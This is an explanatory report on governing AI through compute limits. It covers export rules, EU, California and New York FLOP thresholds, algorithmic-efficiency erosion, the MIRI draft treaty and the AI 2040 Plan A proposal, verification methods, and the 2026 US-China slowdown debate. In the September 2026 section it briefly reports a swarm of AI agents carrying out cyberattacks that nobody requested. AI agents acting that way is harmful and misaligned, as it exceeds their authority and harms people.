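Meanwhile the bureau worked on a replacement, which it sent to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). A draft from early that year also sorted buyers by how many chips they ordered. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* reports that orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified process, while the largest buyers would have had to commit to building infrastructure in the United States. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule.

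The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, ending the worldwide license requirement on which the quotas depended. As Morrison Foerster explains, the bureau went back to requiring licenses only for listed countries. It exempted American-owned buyers in Malaysia and the four other countries it had just added to the list. It still claims authority over advanced chips made abroad, wherever they are going. A Polish company therefore no longer faces a quota. A Malaysian company needs a license, and there is no published figure for how many chips it can expect to get.

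## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

The AI Diffusion Rule counted the chips going into a country. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead count the FLOP used to train a single model, and impose extra duties on its developer if the total passes a fixed threshold. These laws don't cap training compute, so a company can train as large a model as it can afford. A model trained with a hundred times the threshold brings the same duties as one just above it.

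| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup>, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish safety plans and reports on each model | In force since January 1 |
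| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models | Report training runs and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Europe's presumption of risk

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk," which roughly means they are capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU market. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is below the threshold, but would exceed it if trained on 24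 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also explain how it estimated the compute. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

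The developer can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk group because of its capabilities, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The burden of showing whether a model belongs in the group therefore falls on the developer above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and on the Commission below it.

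Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission could keep a model off the market, but training a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is not in itself a reason to do so.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency." It can do this without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member governments can object. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare their companies, and that the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update. The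 Commission still hadn't committed to one by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the official text still sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

The Commission has been quicker to revise a lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. It proposed 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a 2025 working paper and raised this to 10<sup>23</sup> a few months later in its guidelines, which are easier to change than a law. The law firm Orrick compares the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025).

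### From a federal order to state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers had to tell the government about larger training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a small specialized model might help someone design a pathogen. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

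California kept the same compute threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*). The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major change (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

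California law requires every developer above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions (DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) calls these the law's most significant obligations.

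An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Lawmakers removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Only the legislature can now change the threshold, so California has no quick way to act on the yearly recommendations.

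New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with two tests for a model, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million in computing costs. The final version dropped the cost test and copied California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The cost test would have weakened as computing got cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $140 million, but on chips that do the same work at half the price, it would cost about $70 million and fall below the $100 million threshold.

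Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The state's financial regulator will enforce it and has broad power to write rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

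### How a fixed number loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of FLOP. Suppose that lawmakers choose a threshold C, and that each year better methods multiply the value of a FLOP by a factor g. A developer that trains right up to the threshold t years later gets an effective compute of

E(t) = C × g<sup>t</sup>

measured in the FLOP of the year when lawmakers chose the number. To hold effective compute constant, they would have to divide the threshold by g every year. With C at 10<sup>25</sup> and g at 3, the numbers are:

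| Years since the threshold was set | Effective compute of a model at a fixed threshold | Threshold that keeps effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed training-compute threshold admits 27 times as much effective compute after three years as it did at first. The European threshold dates from 2023, so it would now have loosened by about that much.

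DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. V3 did better on most tests with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of at least 2.9 a year. This figure is rough, because one pair of models can't establish a trend and OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute.

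This argument calls for lowering the threshold, but France and Germany wanted to raise it because training runs were growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. A threshold meant to cover only the few leading models has to rise at about that rate.

A regulator who set a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023 would now have to lower it to 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to hold effective compute constant, or raise it to 6.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> to keep up with a frontier growing fourfold each year. The second number is over 1,700 times the first. The AI Act doesn't clearly specify either aim, since the Commission is supposed to make the threshold "reflect the state of the art."

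### How many models cross the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>, with each year adding more models than the one before. It also forecasts that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

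Actual counts are less reliable, because many developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* found that California's thresholds covered only three models when the law was new. For the European threshold, Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, reported 12 models in April 2026, citing Epoch AI. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30. Developers can't have released that many large models in a month, so the two figures probably reflect different counting methods.

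### How large is g?

The usual estimate of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years, a fixed threshold would allow 23 times the original effective compute on the central estimate, with a range of 6 times to almost 150.

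Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Later that year, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues questioned in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* whether a single g exists. They tested innovations one at a time on small models and surveyed other work, but could explain less than a 100-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Most of the rest depended on scale, because some methods help large models much more than small ones.

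Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. A regulator would need the value of g near the legal threshold, where experiments cost millions of dollars and the companies have most of the data.

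OpenAI released some of that data in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

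Bigger training runs and better data also reduce loss, and OpenAI's figures don't separate them from better methods, so the figures don't show that g became seven times larger. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent slope mostly reflects catching up.

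Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. The article expresses doubt about this but notes that the sample of code was small. Two indexes of general capability show no matching break in 2026. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The new data therefore give some reason to think g has risen above 3, but they don't provide a figure that a lawmaker could use.

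### What training FLOP leave out

Even with a perfect estimate of g, training compute would not measure what a model can do, partly because the thresholds ignore compute spent when the model runs. A reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens before answering uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would to write 1,000, and often gives a better answer, but its training total is the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on three of four measures sped up at about the time companies began to use more of this compute along with more reinforcement learning. The fourth, which showed no speedup, gave models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools.

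In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as math problems, and the developer adjusts it to make successful behavior more likely. California's law counts the FLOP used in this stage, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

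Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He estimated how capability scores changed over time at the same pretraining loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3-point annual gain for the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The result also doesn't carry over directly to a compute threshold, because a FLOP count includes reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out.

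Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, far below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, but the model may have learned from one well above it. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines include the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose. That works if one company owns both models, but a company that distills a competitor's model by sending it millions of questions may not know how much compute was used to train that model.

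The thresholds also apply to one model at a time. A developer could combine a planner, a programmer and a checker, each trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and none of them would trigger Europe's presumption. The Commission could still act based on what the models can do, but California's law includes no equivalent power for models under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### A first filter, and what might replace it

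Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend it as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but say it should not determine on its own what precautions a developer takes. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and an outsider can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

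A compute threshold also spares small developers. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $14 million, so a university lab with a tenth of that budget can tell that it is exempt without hiring lawyers. This is a good argument for using a threshold to trigger notification duties, which place little burden on the developer of a harmless model. The argument is weaker if exceeding the threshold brings expensive obligations or if regulators never examine models below it.

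Capability tests would be a more direct measure of what lawmakers care about than training compute is. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already allows them, but a developer can't run them until it has trained at least part of the model. Tests also go out of date as models approach the maximum score, and a poor score may only mean that the tester failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026)). Unlike a FLOP count, it reflects improvements in pretraining methods, because they lower the loss. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A limit based on loss would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning,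 a problem Lorica also describes. Loss is also easy to manipulate. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be very capable.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development each year. Such a rule would cover everything a large developer does, including reinforcement learning and systems of several models, but it would miss a small company that found a much cheaper method. California and New York partly take this approach with their $500 million revenue tests, but the tests apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's law recommends that future safety legislation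 not rely on computing power alone.

Lawmakers could also keep a numerical threshold but revise it on a schedule. The 1922 naval treaty set a date for its technical review, but the AI Act sets no date for reviewing its compute threshold. California's yearly recommendations come closer, but they aren't binding. A law could go further and automatically divide the threshold each year by an assumed value of g. If the law assumed 3 and the true figure was 5, the threshold would still allow 4.6 times the intended effective compute after three years, compared with 125 times if the threshold never changed.

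## Draft treaties that would cap AI compute

Some researchers want governments to go beyond the European and American thresholds and forbid the largest training runs. Andrea Miotti made an early proposal for a global compute cap in 2023. Two other groups have since worked out in more detail who would enforce a limit, how they would check it and when it would end.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft agreement on November 18, 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040*, which recommends a different deal called Plan A. Both groups fear superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think nobody yet knows how to control it. MIRI's agreement would halt progress toward it, possibly for decades, while Plan A would slow progress so that superintelligence arrives in about 2040.

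### What MIRI would limit

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets these limits:

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run below those limits | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Any smaller training run | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No restriction |
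| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |

The ban on new training starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, far below the current frontier. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of that size costs about $1.4 million, and DeepSeek used more than three times as much compute to train V3 in 2024. The lower cap on further training applies to existing models. By the authors' count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, so the draft limits how much anyone may train them further.

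Before starting a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to show the agreement's technical staff all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. The technical staff could exempt work they considered safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

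The limit on groups of chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The authors calculate that 16 of them, running efficiently, would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Countries would have 120 days to bring all larger groups into declared sites. A big data center could stay where it was, under the same owner, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger site and use it over the internet.

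The draft counts memory as well as speed, unlike the American chip rules of 2023. A group of chips also exceeds the limit if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s. By speed alone, it would take 107 of Nvidia's H20 chips to exceed the limit, but each one has at least 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 would be enough.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally buy chips from one another, but they would need the consent of the agreement's governing council to buy chipmaking machines, because a country might otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy either. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, might take part through a separate arrangement,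 as it already does for nuclear inspections.

Most of these limits are qualitative, since they apply to a single training run or group of chips. The draft sets no national totals or ratio. It does allow the council to limit annual world production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling, which would be a quantitative limit.

### Why compute, and who could change the numbers

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because they want to stop a dangerous model before it exists, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their compute limits as best guesses, set low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

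An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They could add others, but every decision would need unanimous consent. A technical body under a director-general would run inspections and propose changes to the limits, and any council member could veto a proposed change. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

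That is much faster than amending the 1922 naval treaty or California's law, but a lasting change would still need both Washington and Beijing to agree. If better training methods made the 10<sup>24</sup> limit too loose and one of the two governments wanted to keep it there, a lowered limit would return to its old level after a month.

MIRI's draft cites the Washington treaty, which named the ships to be scrapped, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The comparison is loose, because the draft would not require anyone to delete a model or destroy a working chip. Companies could keep running existing models that exceed the training limit. The ban on training new models above that limit is closer to the naval building holiday, which did not affect existing ships.

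The 1922 ship lists are a better precedent for the draft's chip register, and Scher and colleagues also cite them for that. Each country would report the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number of the chips in every large group, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The naval powers had 70 capital ships to list, while the United States and China together have about 19 million AI chips by CSIS's count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can carry out such measures, not that they would work.

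The agreement would have no fixed end date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a track record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It also calls for strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI from then on.

### Plan A

Plan A is written as a year-by-year story. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the authors expect they really would. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote some of the text.

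In the story, the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to jointly control the supply of new chips and to find the existing ones. They move almost all of them to data centers that each side can audit. The authors estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the world then pauses all new training while the governments negotiate. Training resumes under a ceiling on how capable models may be. The two countries raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. They use large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and go further only when they are confident they have solved alignment.

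Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, describes the rules in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centers that serve customers would keep their customers' data private. Those that train models would publish a record of what they did, including their methods. Each country would regulate its own companies without a world regulator, and the other countries could check what those companies were doing.

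Unlike MIRI, the AI Futures Project would let the world's stock of chips keep growing. An answer in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* explains that a secret project can learn of a better algorithm but can't easily get more chips. The plan therefore holds back algorithmic progress and lets the supervised projects advance by adding compute. Governments do limit compute later in the story, but for economic reasons. AI and robots make the economy grow so fast that countries agree to hold growth to about one doubling a year, using tradable permits for compute and robots.

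| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | FLOP in one training run | Capability of new models |
| Total stock of chips | May grow, unless the council limits production | Grows under supervision, with permits later |
| Who sets the limits | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto | The United States and China together |
| Training research | Bans on work that could lead to superintelligence | Publication, with limits on better algorithms |
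| Planned end | When AI is safe to develop, possibly after decades | Around 2040, or later if alignment takes longer |

The AI Futures Project considered a full stop like MIRI's, which it calls Plan S. It expects that even a well-run Plan S could collapse within a decade or so and start another race. Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades before they lapsed in 2026. He adds that a long halt would give any secret project more time, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually make a dangerous model possible on ordinary university equipment.

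The project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 percent even if they do. He has come to think the United States should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match those rules. As an early step, he suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research.

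### How inspectors would check

Unlike the naval treaties, both AI plans require inspection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide inspection into two tasks, confirming that each declared use of chips is what the owner says it is and confirming that there are no undeclared uses.

Inspectors would start with the chip registers, which they could compare with the sales records of the few companies that design and make AI chips. Satellite photographs offer a separate check on large data centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Electricity records offer another. Inspectors could then visit the data centers, count the chips and compare serial numbers.

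Inspectors would need some proof of what the chips were doing. The owner could declare every job the chips ran, and inspectors could repeat a sample of those jobs on a computer that both sides trust. If the results matched, the declaration would probably be accurate. Power meters would show roughly how much work the site had done in total, so inspectors could check whether the declared jobs accounted for it.

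A training run at MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would use about a tenth of a month's computing on 10,000 H100s. At a site with 100,000 H100s it would use about 1 percent, so inspectors would have to account for at least 99 percent of the month's computing to rule out a hidden run of that size.

Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and identified six methods, or layers, that could each provide largely independent evidence:

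| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Some features in use, but serious technical problems remain |
| Taps on the network | Devices examine the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | In need of development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show total activity, and trusted computers repeat some of the jobs | In need of development |
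| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and sensors | Already possible |

The three methods that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the three technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. The researchers found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, though many of the devices don't exist yet or still need serious testing.

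Their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is far stricter, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would be hard to enforce. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. To find the smaller groups of chips, each government would have to search its own territory while inspectors watched and judged whether the government was really trying.

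Alexander says the monitoring equipment for Plan A could be ready in one to two years. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 Center for a New American Security report that estimated two to five years for secure controls built into chips, but they had seen little progress since. Until such controls exist, MIRI's proposal would rely on inspectors with constant access to the chips. If the technical body couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

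Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data center.

Some AI agreements would be harder to verify than a limit on large data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) predicts severe political resistance to detailed inspection of mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons.

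### What the inspectors would learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access a country gives to prove it is keeping an agreement can also reveal its secrets. A government wants to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure the rival isn't cheating. But that access may expose weaknesses the government could exploit in a war, so the rival has good reason to refuse. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would satisfy the government without revealing more than the rival can tolerate.

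In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to AI. He begins with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. A ban on underground tests required inspections because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

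Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs without banning them. He argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better AI tools, for example, would help inspectors find violations but would also help them infer secrets from the same records. If negotiators restricted the records to protect those secrets, domestic opponents could point to the remaining doubt and demand more access. A country that expected its lead to bring a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept even this much monitoring.

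The problem is serious for MIRI's draft because inspectors would read the training code and data, which are among the things AI companies most want to protect. The draft bars inspectors from taking away data or storage devices and requires a log of what they look at, but they could still remember useful ideas. Baker and colleagues hope that machines could check the code and report only whether it complied. That would reveal much less, but it depends on technical methods that aren't ready. An agreement signed soon would have to rely more on human inspectors, which would probably reveal more.

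Plan A largely avoids this difficulty by making companies publish their training methods, so an inspector would have fewer secrets to steal. But the leading companies would have to give up those secrets at the start, and the AI Futures Project expects them to oppose the plan strongly. Companies would still keep the finished models private, because a secret project could use a stolen or published model to catch up.

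In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes the claim that Plan A would work between countries that don't trust each other. He argues that each country would still have to trust the initial chip declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He also notes that some core work on verification had not started or was behind schedule, by the project's own assessment.

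### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." They include it because algorithmic progress would loosen a fixed limit on groups of chips, just as it loosens a legal threshold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A sudden discovery could be worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone saved about two years of ordinary progress.

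That reasoning is sound, but the research ban would be much harder to verify than the limit on chips, because a new algorithm needs no building or power line. MIRI's proposal would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. MIRI thinks this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research.

Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected to Plan A's policy of publication, arguing that AI has advanced so quickly because ideas are shared freely, and that governments should let only cleared researchers see the most advanced work. The project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but it was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and could limit the harm. Another reader pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient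 method, each could use it without the other finding out.

### Surveillance

Astral Codex Ten reports that critics have called the chip controls in Plan A "Orwellian" and a "global panopticon," and compares their criticism to a Silicon Valley habit of claiming that only a world dictatorship could enforce an ordinary regulation. The comparison is fair for the chips themselves, because industrial sites are already closely supervised. MIRI notes, for example, that American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors.

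The objection is stronger against MIRI's plan to track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse such powers, and they suggest narrow legal authority, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. They mainly reply that the alternative would be worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people with unrivaled power. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely soon.

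### If the agreement fails

Neither plan would destroy existing chips, so a country that quit could quickly start a large training run. Scher and colleagues discuss scrapping the chips and the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI. They rely instead on early detection and a promise of enforcement, beginning with sanctions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which shares an author with the draft, says enforcement could extend to destroying AI infrastructure.

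The danger is greater under Plan A, because the stock of chips would keep growing. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, countries could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He proposes making the new chips unusable if the deal ends. In the story, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its chips rather than let the other capture them. Another option is a switch that lets each country disable the other's new chips.

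Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could improve itself, calls the extra chips "dry tinder." The AI Futures Project takes the criticism seriously and has suggested studying a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute. Larsen writes that building more data centers is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable and the new chips would be destroyed. No one has yet built or tested a system for destroying them.

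## The 2026 debate over a US-China slowdown and unequal shares

MIRI's draft and Plan A both depend on a deal between the United States and China. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for incidents, but had not agreed on any limit on compute. Americans who wanted a limit disagreed about what Washington would have to offer China to get one.

### September to November 2026

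In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Their employers took up the idea on the weekend of September 12, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

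Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then common limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible." He did not propose a compute cap or a halt to training.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favorably. Karpf was less impressed, noting that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The naval powers had a similar problem in 1936, when only the two with the largest shares still wanted the ratios.

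President Trump rejected a slowdown the same weekend, saying America had to stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping was meanwhile at a summit in New Delhi, offering developing countries a Chinese-led network for open-source AI.

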